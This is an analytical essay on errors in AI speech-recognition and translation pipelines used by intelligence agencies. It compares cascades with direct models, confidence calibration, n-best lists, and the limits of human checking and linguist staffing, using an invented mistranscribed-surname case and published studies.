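Connecting old databases and checking AI output probably cost more than storing the audio. An ordinary phone line carries 8,000 bytes of sound a second, so a million ten-minute calls a day would fill about 1,750 terabytes a year without compression, which a large agency can afford. The late replacement of the American target database suggests that connecting old databases is more expensive. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could use up the time that AI saves.

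Agencies also don't keep every source. Directive 206 generally requires an agency to preserve a record of a source outside its normal storage, such as a chat transcript, for only one year. An analyst who reopens the clinic case in 2028 may find that the link is intact but the file no longer exists.

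## Would sharing uncertainty, or using a single model, reduce the errors?

In a plain cascade, each model passes on one answer without indicating how uncertain it is. An agency could have every model also pass on its main alternatives, or it could replace several of the models with one direct model that goes from the recording to the final text.

### What the top transcript hides

In the invented call of 4 May, the line crackled and the software wrote "Nasr" for "Nasser", which eventually put forty of Nasser's calls in another man's record. Suppose these were the speech recognizer's candidates, given here in English and slightly shortened:

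| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Karim Nasr will deliver the pipes on Thursday | 0.30 |
| Karim Nasser will deliver the pipes on Thursday | 0.27 |
| Karim Nasr will deliver pipes on Thursday | 0.18 |
| Karim Nasser will deliver pipes on Thursday | 0.17 |
| All other sentences | 0.08 |

A plain cascade sends the translator only the first line, while an n-best list would send all four. Adding up the lines for each surname gives 0.48 for "Nasr" and 0.44 for "Nasser", so the recognizer rated them almost equally likely. Sums like these are *confidence scores* for a single word. They are more useful than the 0.30 for the whole sentence, which is low partly because of uncertainty about "the".

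An n-best list can leave out important alternatives. If ten words in a passage could each plausibly be either of two words, there are 1,024 possible versions of the passage, and the best five may differ only in small words and all contain the same surname. A lattice stores each doubtful word as a fork whose branches rejoin afterward, so twenty branches can hold all 1,024 versions.

Once a later stage has both surnames, it can weigh them against other evidence. Suppose the dealer's earlier deliveries and his address near the clinic favor Nasser by 0.8 to 0.2. The software multiplies the two scores for each man and then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

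Nasser: 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.352

Nasr: 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096

0.352 / (0.352 + 0.096) = 0.79

The combined estimate is 79% for Nasser, although the top transcript has "Nasr". In the earlier version of this example, the linking software also used the address and past deliveries, but it treated "Nasr" as certain and so chose the exact match.

The calculation ignores the 8% for other sentences and treats the context as new information. If the recognizer already favored one surname because it is common, and the context score reflects the same fact, the software counts that fact twice.

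A 79% estimate is wrong about one time in five, so the software should store both names with their probabilities rather than file the delivery under Nasser alone. It should not add a phone number to either man's record until somebody has listened to the call. In the invented case, that delay would have prevented the false merge even if the estimate had favored the wrong man.

The result depends heavily on which context the software uses. Suppose it instead favored Nasr by 0.8 to 0.2 because the police once questioned him about smuggling. The same sound would then give Nasr a probability of 81%, and the call would look like new evidence against him, even though the software picked him because he was already under suspicion.

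The number of alternatives also multiplies at each stage. If three stages each produce five versions of everything they receive, one call ends up with 125 results. A system has to discard most of them, and it would make sense to keep the ones that differ in a name, a date or a "not".

### From lattices to language models

Translating a lattice is an old idea. In *Neural Lattice-to-Sequence Models for Uncertain Inputs*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2017) built a translation model that took in a whole lattice with its probabilities. On Spanish telephone conversations translated into English, it did better than translating only the top transcript or using the lattice without the probabilities.

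Lattices suit current recognizers less well. In a model like Whisper, each new word depends on all the words before it, so candidate sentences that differ early on don't merge neatly later. N-best lists are easier to use, because a language model can be given several transcripts as ordinary text and asked to work out what the speaker most likely said.

Recent results are mixed. Corrections based on a second recognizer's output barely improved Bagpiper's answers, perhaps because its transcripts had few errors. Trinh and colleagues had more success with doubtful names, where an intelligence agency would most want help.

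Choosing the most probable candidate from a list does not always give the best result. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, 2026) describes an entry from the German university KIT in a competition at IWSLT, an annual conference on speech translation. The system produced several candidate outputs, some from the whole recording and some from shorter segments of it. Picking the candidate the model rated most probable worked very well for transcription but worsened results on tasks that depend on meaning. This method tended to select outputs based on the segments, which lacked the context of the whole recording.

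Ugan solved this by combining probability with *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which favors the candidate that agrees most with the others. If four of five summaries say that Nasser is bringing pipes and the fifth says he is bringing weapons, this method will normally reject the fifth, even if it has the highest score. The method would not help if all five summaries came from a transcript with the wrong surname.

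A general warning about possible errors, like the one Jung and Choi tried, can't replace a list of alternative outputs (an n-best list), because only the list identifies the doubtful word and gives another reading of it.

### When is 80% really 80%?

All of this depends on calibration. If the recognizer's 0.48 and 0.44 are badly off, so is the 79%. To measure calibration, engineers run a model on recordings with correct transcripts, group the output by confidence, and count how much of each group is right. In this invented test, the same recognizer processes 1,000 names from news broadcasts and 1,000 from phone calls in a dialect that it has rarely met:

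| Average confidence | Names in news | Right | Names in dialect calls | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 94% | 300 | 75% |
| 75% | 300 | 76% | 400 | 55% |
| 55% | 100 | 53% | 300 | 40% |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

News: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 points

Dialect: 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 = 18.5 points

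The recognizer assigns lower confidence to the dialect calls, but that confidence is still much too high. If the agency automatically files every name in the top group, 6% of the names from the news and 25% of those from the dialect calls will be wrong.

Dialects cause confident errors because a model's confidence comes from its training recordings. A dialect word that was rare in those recordings may sound like a standard word that was common. The model then gives the standard word a high score, and no other word scores close to it.

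A simple correction is *temperature scaling*, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With T = 2, a choice of 90% against 10% becomes 75% against 25%. The order stays the same, so scaling makes the model less sure of a wrong name but doesn't find the right one. To choose T, engineers need correct transcripts of calls in that dialect, which take a linguist hours to produce. They also need to know which calls are in the dialect, and software often gets this wrong.

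Good calibration is not enough. A recognizer that gave every name 70% confidence and got 70% of them right would have zero calibration error, but its scores would not help anyone decide which names to check.

Each stage also scores its output as if its input were correct. If the translator is 95% confident in its translation of a sentence whose surname has a score of 0.48, the chance that both the surname and the translation are right is about 46%. An analyst who sees only the 95% will trust the sentence far too much.

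Confidence scores offer little protection against crafted audio, because the attacker searches for sound that raises the model's probability for the false sentence. When the attack succeeds, the model may be more confident in that sentence than in most real speech. Calibration tests on ordinary calls can't reveal this. A staged lie also correctly gets a high score, because the score measures confidence in which words the caller said, not whether they are true.

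### One model from sound to summary

A direct model doesn't have to choose between "Nasr" and "Nasser" before it starts translating, and it can still use tone of voice and other clues in the sound as it writes the final text. It should therefore make fewer errors than a chain, but the measurements only partly support this.

Besides comparing the order of translation and summarization, Jeon and colleagues built a real chain for their news recordings. A separate recognizer transcribed the English speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro summarized the transcript, and a second copy of Gemini translated the summary, or the two copies worked in the opposite order. They compared this with giving Gemini the audio directly. These are the average scores for similarity to professional summaries across 24 languages:

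| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Chain, translate first | 0.684 |
| Gemini alone, translate first, no examples | 0.686 |
| Chain, summarize first | 0.688 |
| Gemini alone, summarize first, no examples | 0.691 |
| Gemini alone, summarize first, five examples | 0.727 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that errors passed from stage to stage made the chain worse. The chain did score lower, but the prompts they print for it contain no examples, so the fair comparison is with Gemini without examples. The gap is then only 0.002 or 0.003. The gap is larger on a second score, xCOMET, but the researchers calculated xCOMET in two ways, and it is unclear which they used for the chain.

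The chain's task was also easy, because the audio was a computer voice reading edited news in English. A noisy call in dialect would produce more errors to pass on. The chain passed on a single transcript with a note that it might contain errors, so the test doesn't show how a chain that passed on n-best lists would perform.

The same study shows that direct models also have trouble processing speech. When the researchers gave Qwen3-Omni the original English text instead of the recording, its average score rose from 0.666 to 0.682. That gain is several times the gap between Gemini and the chain, even though the recordings were of clear speech.

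The case for direct models looks stronger in the Arabic entity test by Saidi and colleagues. Their label error rate counts only the labels, so a model gets credit for marking a person's name even if it spells the name wrong. A stricter score also requires the right words:

| System | Labels only | Labels and words |
|---|---|---|
| Best cascade | 51.3% | 50.2% |
| Direct, AraBEST-RQ 300M | 37.0% | 43.5% |
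| Direct, Whisper-medium | 38.8% | 38.0% |
| Direct, Whisper-large-v3 | 59.6% | 59.1% |
| Direct, AraBEST-RQ 600M (6,000 hours) | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Direct, AraBEST-RQ 600M (14,000 hours) | 99.8% | 100% |

By the stricter score, the best direct model is still 12 points ahead of the best cascade. Whisper-medium is the better choice for an agency that needs names, even though the other leading model has the better headline figure. But three of the five direct models did worse than the best cascade, and two of those barely worked. Saidi and colleagues suspect that the larger models were harder to train with only eight hours of labeled speech.

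Some of the cascade's errors came from its extraction model rather than the handoff, since the model had an F1 score of only 0.77 even with correct transcripts. The researchers had also trained it on correct transcripts, so its training data included none of a recognizer's typical mistakes. Training it on the recognizer's own output might close part of the gap without changing the design.

### Why cascades keep winning competitions

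Cascades have done better in speech translation, where the two approaches have been compared directly for longer. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that cascades again beat direct systems in the 2024 and 2025 IWSLT competitions. The 2025 competition had 32 teams and covered tasks from live translation to dialect speech (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*). A research group in Valencia chose a cascade for its 2026 live translation entry, citing those results and the freedom to pick each component (*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, 2026).

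Training data explains much of this. A cascade can learn from transcribed recordings and, separately, from translated texts, both of which are plentiful for major languages. A direct model ideally needs recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer. An agency with a good Pashto speech recognizer and a good Pashto translation system can connect them today.

Papi and colleagues compared 22 systems on 16 sets of recordings covering 13 language pairs. Six were language models that accept audio, four were older speech models and twelve were cascades, all small enough for researchers to run themselves. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the two best of the six language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in several conditions.

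People preferred the cascade when the output was English, as it would be for an American agency. Native speakers rated 60 translations for each language pair, on a scale that runs to 100:

| Into English from | Cascade | Voxtral |
|---|---|---|
| German | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Spanish | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| Italian | 90.4 | 81.0 |

Across all eight language pairs, including those out of English, the averages were closer, at 81.7 and 80.4. The raters found ten omissions in Voxtral's translations and six in the cascade's. Both counts are small, but an omission from an English translation is serious when the reader can't check the original.

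### Same language model, different design

Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using a single model, because the competing systems also contain different language models. For example, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) gives Qwen3-Omni a score of 0.880 for translation into English, compared with 0.852 for a chain of Whisper and Gemma 3, and presents this as a sign that cascades are vulnerable to errors passed between stages. But Qwen may simply translate better than Gemma. The study also counted Voxtral, which scored 0.861, as a cascade because a separate model turned its translation into speech, even though Voxtral translated directly from the audio.

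Papi and colleagues therefore also compared Qwen3-Omni with cascades built on the same language model, Qwen3. Qwen3-Omni, the direct version, beat the cascade with Whisper in all seven comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.6 points out of 100. Cascades with other recognizers scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Omni in two of the seven. People notice a difference of two points about 90% of the time, so the direct design has a modest but real advantage.

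Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, used the same kind of matching but found results less favorable to direct models. He tested three slightly older open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash on tasks such as sorting news by topic and answering common-sense questions. The cascades did at least as well as every open direct model on tasks that the words alone could settle. They also did better than most of the open direct models at recognizing emotion and sarcasm, where access to the voice should have helped the direct models.

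He then examined two of the direct models and found the words of the transcript in their internal activity. When he removed this text information, performance collapsed. Those models still relied on a transcript, but it was internal and users could not read it.

The hidden transcript can contain the same mistakes. One spoken question mentioned a "mountie", a Canadian police officer. Both the direct model Ultravox and the matching cascade turned the word into "Amante", lost the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In most of those cases, the transcript was correct but the language model misjudged the topic. A direct model is therefore a poor second opinion on a cascade that uses the same language model, though a direct model built on a different language model may be more useful.

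Not all direct models work this way. Qwen2-Audio disagreed with its matching cascade much more often, but its answers were not better when they differed. Billa did not test Voxtral or Qwen3-Omni, the strongest direct models in the translation tests. Both learned from speech at an earlier stage of training than most of the other direct models.

### Noise, dialects and long calls

The two studies also disagree about noise, which matters for intercepts. In Billa's test, with other voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell from 90.4% to 80.2%. The best cascade lost only 2.6 points. A buyer who chose Gemini for its two-point lead on clean audio would have had a system almost six points less accurate than the cascade in that noise.

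Papi and colleagues, by contrast, found that five of the six language models with audio input were at least as robust to noise as the cascades. Noise hurt every system, and background voices cut even the best scores by at least 38%. The cascades' speech recognizers often invented text, and their translation models, which had no access to the sound, passed it on or made it worse.

The age of the models can't fully explain the different results, because Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal were tested in both studies. The tasks probably explain more. A system can judge whether a sentence is positive even if half the words are wrong, but a translation has to get the words right, and an invented sentence ruins it. Billa also used synthetic English speech, while the translation test used human speakers of seven languages. Intercepted calls are more like the translation test, so its result is the better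 guide for an agency.

Direct models also have some advantage with dialects. When speakers switched from standard Mandarin to a regional dialect, translation scores fell by 32% to 49% in the cascades and by 14% to 28% in the language models with audio input. Those percentages don't reflect how well each system translated standard Mandarin to begin with. The results may differ for Arabic dialects.

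Cascades did better on long recordings. Two of the older direct models lost more than 90% of their score when translating an entire talk instead of single sentences, while most cascades lost little or nothing. Voxtral also did well. Cascades were even more stable on emotional speech, although their translation models received none of the emotion in the voice.

For names, the choice of language model seems to matter more than whether the system is a cascade or a single model. In speeches from the European Parliament, one of the leading cascades translated 65.1% of names exactly right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that accepts audio, translated 65.8%. Some of the failures will be harmless differences in spelling, but neither design is close to translating names reliably.

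### The transcript as evidence

A direct model removes the handoff between recognition and translation, but it also removes the transcript that a linguist would use to find an error. With a cascade, a linguist who doubts an English sentence can read the Arabic transcript and see whether recognition or translation went wrong. Analysts can search transcripts for a name in Arabic script. Engineers can replace the recognizer without changing the translator, and measure each one separately. With a direct model, a linguist can check the English only by playing the recording, so a working link to the right few seconds of audio becomes even more important.

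An agency can also have a direct model produce a transcript. The Arabic entity models do this automatically, since their output is the transcript with labels in it. Adding the labels reduced Whisper-medium's word error rate from 22.0% to 20.7%.

A transcript that a model writes separately from its translation is weaker evidence. The model might write "Nasser" in the Arabic and "Nasr" in the English, and the Arabic would then not show where "Nasr" came from. If both contain "Nasr", they may share the same mistake. A mismatch is still worth an alert, because at least one must be wrong.

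For triage, where nobody reads most of the transcripts, an agency can reasonably choose whichever design scores better on its own noisy calls. If a call may end up in a person's record, the agency has good reason to keep a transcript and the alternatives to every name in it. A direct model might well have got "Nasser" right on 4 May. But if it had written "Nasr", its English summary alone would not have shown that "Nasser" was almost as likely.

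## What can human checking catch?

Agencies often promise that a person checks what their software produces, but what that person can catch depends on what they can see. Suppose again that in the invented call of 4 May a man says in Arabic, "My cousin thinks Nasser hid the pipes in the clinic," and that a finished report claims Nasser is hiding launch tubes there. Three people might check the claim: a linguist who plays the recording, an analyst who knows no Arabic and reads the English translation, and a commander who reads only the report.

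| Error | Linguist with the audio | Analyst with the translation | Commander with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misheard a surname | Yes | Only if it clashes with other facts | Only if it clashes with other facts |
| "Tubes" instead of "pipes" | Yes | Only if it sounds odd | No |
| The cousin's opinion became a fact | Yes | Yes | No |
| The call went into the wrong man's record | Only with the record open | Only with the record open | No |
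| Three reports repeat one call | No | Only with call numbers | Only with call numbers |
| The caller staged a lie | Perhaps, from the voice | Only if another source contradicts it | Only if another source contradicts it |
| Triage ranked an important call too low | No | No | No |

Nobody catches the last error because the call never reaches any of them.

The commander can catch very little by reading, but can ask whether anyone has listened to the call. In the Chinese ship case, officials stopped the boarding after looking into how the analyst had produced the report. Pierre Vandier, a French admiral and senior NATO commander, told Defense One that commanders must be able to critique what AI shows them so they are not fooled by a "false presentation of things".

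### Wrong translations that people believe

An analyst who can't read the original has to judge a translation by whether the English seems right. *Fluency Over Adequacy*, a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat (2018), found that people reacted strongly to clumsy translations but much less to fluent ones with the wrong meaning.

*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) measured how often bad translations are convincing. Sixty-three professional translators scored machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They first scored believability, judging from the English alone whether the meaning was likely to match the original, and then scored accuracy by comparing the two. Among translations with below-average accuracy, 26% of those from Arabic, 19% from Farsi and 22% from Korean scored above average for believability.

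One speaker explained that the negative of a film called *Sputnik* escaped a fire because it was downtown. One translation, "'putnik' was an interactive film", was fairly believable. Another, "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", was less believable but kept the important facts, so a reader relying on instinct would have chosen the wrong translation.

Those translation systems are old. Current models make fewer serious errors, but their English is rarely clumsy, so readers have fewer signs of the errors that remain.

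Clumsy English doesn't always make readers suspicious of a translation. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters in many languages, so the matching picture showed a decorated floor. The faulty translation began "Write letters", which suggested the other picture, of sticky notes.

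Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. The 63 who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice any type, including awkward English that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers prepared the test. Misleading translations led them to the wrong picture more often, but their confidence did not measurably fall. Xiao and colleagues concluded that these visitors relied on the translations mainly because they could not evaluate them, and less because they thought them correct.

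Showing people the original text does not ensure that they catch missing content. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people source texts next to either an easy-to-read version or one that kept more of the content. People rated the more faithful version higher for simple stories, but not for difficult literary and philosophical prose. The study asked for only one overall rating, so some readers may have noticed missing content without lowering their rating.

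### Intelligence analysts reading Persian

The most relevant experiment used real intelligence analysts. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) describes a routine called scanning. Analysts who know a subject but not the language read machine translations and mark each item as relevant or "nothing to report". Linguists then translate the items marked relevant before anyone uses them in a report.

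Twenty-six analysts from a US agency scanned Persian comments on news articles about the war in Ukraine and about Hezbollah and ISIS. All had at least three months' experience of such work, and their answers were scored against those of two Persian linguists. With a single translation from a neural network, the analysts correctly identified who or what a comment was about almost 80% of the time. They were right about whether it was positive or negative 70.5% of the time, and 67.7% of the time when the translation was poor.

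Some analysts also saw a second neural translation, from a system trained on different data. By the study's estimate, this would raise a 75% chance of judging relevance correctly to 87%. Adding a crude word-by-word translation instead would raise it to 82%, and adding both would raise it to 84%, which is less than the second neural translation would achieve alone.

The test favored the second translation, because Martindale and Carpuat had deliberately included comments that the first system translated badly and the second translated well. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic. But in the test, the analysts' confidence rose along with their accuracy and remained a good guide to it.

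The additional translations did not significantly help analysts judge whether a comment was positive or negative. Martindale and Carpuat therefore advise agencies to keep the existing rule that someone who knows the language must verify a machine translation before anyone reports from it. The systems in the study predate large language models, which would probably raise the scores, but the rule still makes sense for a sentence whose meaning depends on one ambiguous word.

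### Do warnings and back-translation help?

An agency could also give readers a signal about quality. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four kinds of signal on 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each person saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 advice with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer. Half of the translations needed a reviewer, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

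| Aid | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The last column gives the share of all decisions. Every aid except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions, but even with the best aid they got almost a quarter wrong. They were also generally better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones, although rejecting bad ones matters more in a safety check.

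These people could read the original but not the translation, while an analyst can read the translation but not the original. Translating the English back into Arabic would give the analyst another text they can't read. Highlighting might work better for an analyst, because the marks would be on English words instead of Spanish ones. But the software has to find the errors first, and Martindale and Carpuat note that the best systems in a 2023 competition scored below 0.3 out of 1 at marking them.

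Earlier results on back-translation conflict. According to Ki and colleagues, it helped physicians detect critical errors in clinical translations. But the review *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes an experiment in which back-translation made users more confident without improving the text they produced.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) cites earlier work in which highlighting low-confidence words in transcripts made corrections slightly more accurate but no faster. Highlighting could also draw a linguist's attention away from errors that the recognizer scored with high confidence, such as a wrong surname.

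### Experts in a hurry

A wrong suggestion can mislead even a checker who knows the subject. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct judgment.

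Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier studies of time pressure disagree, and some found that people relied less on automation when they had to hurry.

Whether people see the AI's answer before making their own decision may explain part of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes two earlier experiments in which people under time pressure tended to stick with the AI's recommendation if they saw it first, and with their own decision if they had already made one. A linguist who reads "Nasr" in the software's version and then listens to a crackling line may hear "Nasr", so an agency could have linguists write down doubtful names before seeing that version.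 None of these studies tested people listening to speech, but the precaution takes only a few seconds.

A checker also needs to be able to say that the recording is unclear. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice become less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. Money helped somewhat. In one experiment with 853 people, higher stakes made those who saw unrequested advice more willing to withhold judgment and more often correct. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer and tended to defer more to wrong advice. An agency can't assume that its staff will be more skeptical because a decision is important.

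### What a random sample finds

Suppose software processes 10,000 calls and gets 2% of them seriously wrong. Linguists who check 100 of the calls at random against the audio will find, on average, two of the 200 errors and leave 198, even if they recognize every error in the calls they check.

| Calls checked | Errors found, out of 200 | Chance of seeing one planted call |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1% |
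| 1,000 | 20 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50% |

There is also a 13% chance that a sample of 100 contains no errors at all:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Random samples are better for measuring quality. If linguists find 20 errors in a random sample of 1,000 calls, the true error rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. If they find two errors in 100 calls, the range widens to between 0.2% and 7%.

Linguists will find more errors if they check the calls where errors are common. Suppose 1,000 of the calls are in a difficult dialect and contain 150 of the 200 errors. A random sample of 100 of those calls would contain about 15 errors. But it would never include a planted call in another dialect, so an agency that expects deception has to keep checking some calls at random from the whole set.

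### Checking whatever would trigger action

An agency can instead choose which calls to check based on the actions they might lead to. A linguist would listen to the recording before anyone made an arrest, approved a strike or added a name to a watchlist because of a call.

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 calls contain a real reason to act. If one in ten of the 200 errors makes a harmless call look threatening, another 20 calls will seem to require action. Linguists who check all 40 will find 20 errors, ten times as many as in the random sample of 100, while checking fewer than half as many calls. Errors are concentrated in these 40 calls because real threats are rare and a mistranslation can easily create a false one.

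The rule also makes crafted audio riskier for an attacker. If the planted sentence is meant to provoke a raid, the chance that a linguist hears the recording rises from 1% to 100%. A staged conversation still passes this check, because the caller actually said the words.

This kind of review can still fail. In the Israeli "payment" case, the person checking the translation missed the error at first. The linguist needs the audio, enough time and the freedom to disagree.

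The rule also won't catch an error that makes a threat look harmless, because such a call doesn't trigger it. Random checks will almost never find these errors either. If one call in a million is an important one that triage missed, a linguist who samples 1,000 calls has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A better test is to feed triage some old calls that are known to matter and count how many it flags.

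Some damage also builds up even when no single call would trigger action. In the invented case, forty of Nasser's calls went into Nasr's record. The check therefore has to cover every call that a decision depends on, including the one that first linked Nasser's phone number to Nasr.

### Too few linguists

Human checking requires people who know the languages, and they are scarce. Michal Rahimi reports in *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) that in 2016 fewer than 500 people across the three British services had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. In the United States, at least 80% of special operations forces are supposed to have some foreign language ability, but in 2023 only three of the Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met that target.

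Those figures are old and show a shortage more clearly than a decline. The evidence of decline is stronger in training. In 2004, Britain made languages optional in the exams taken at 16, and within 20 years they made up less than 3% of A-levels, the exams taken at 18. The Defense Language Institute in California, which teaches languages to American troops, went from nearly 1,450 instructors to just under 1,250 between early February and early April 2025, according to a source with access to internal data, quoted in Monterey County Now's *Force Reduction*. It also faced a $30 million budget cut.

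Rahimi argues that AI can't replace linguists, because it invents content, performs poorly in languages with little training data and misses cultural nuances. Rahimi therefore wants both countries to recruit and train more linguists. Meanwhile, DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* reports a Pentagon contract with LILT, a Californian company, to supply AI translation to forces worldwide.

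The case for the software is strong because a call that nobody processes is also a risk, as the FBI's backlog showed. Suppose an agency collects a million hours of audio a year, of which 1,000 hours matter. Its 20 linguists can together review 20,000 hours, or 2% of the total. If they pick recordings at random, they will hear about 20 of the important hours. If software ranks the recordings and its top 20,000 hours include 600 of the important ones, the linguists will hear thirty times as many. They will still miss 400 important hours, compared with about 980 without the software.

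Software can't remove the need for linguists, because it produces more alerts for them to check. If 40 calls in every 10,000 would trigger action, an agency that processes a million calls a day has 4,000 to check. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 240 full-time linguists, close to half the number of qualified people the British forces had in 2016 for all languages and duties.
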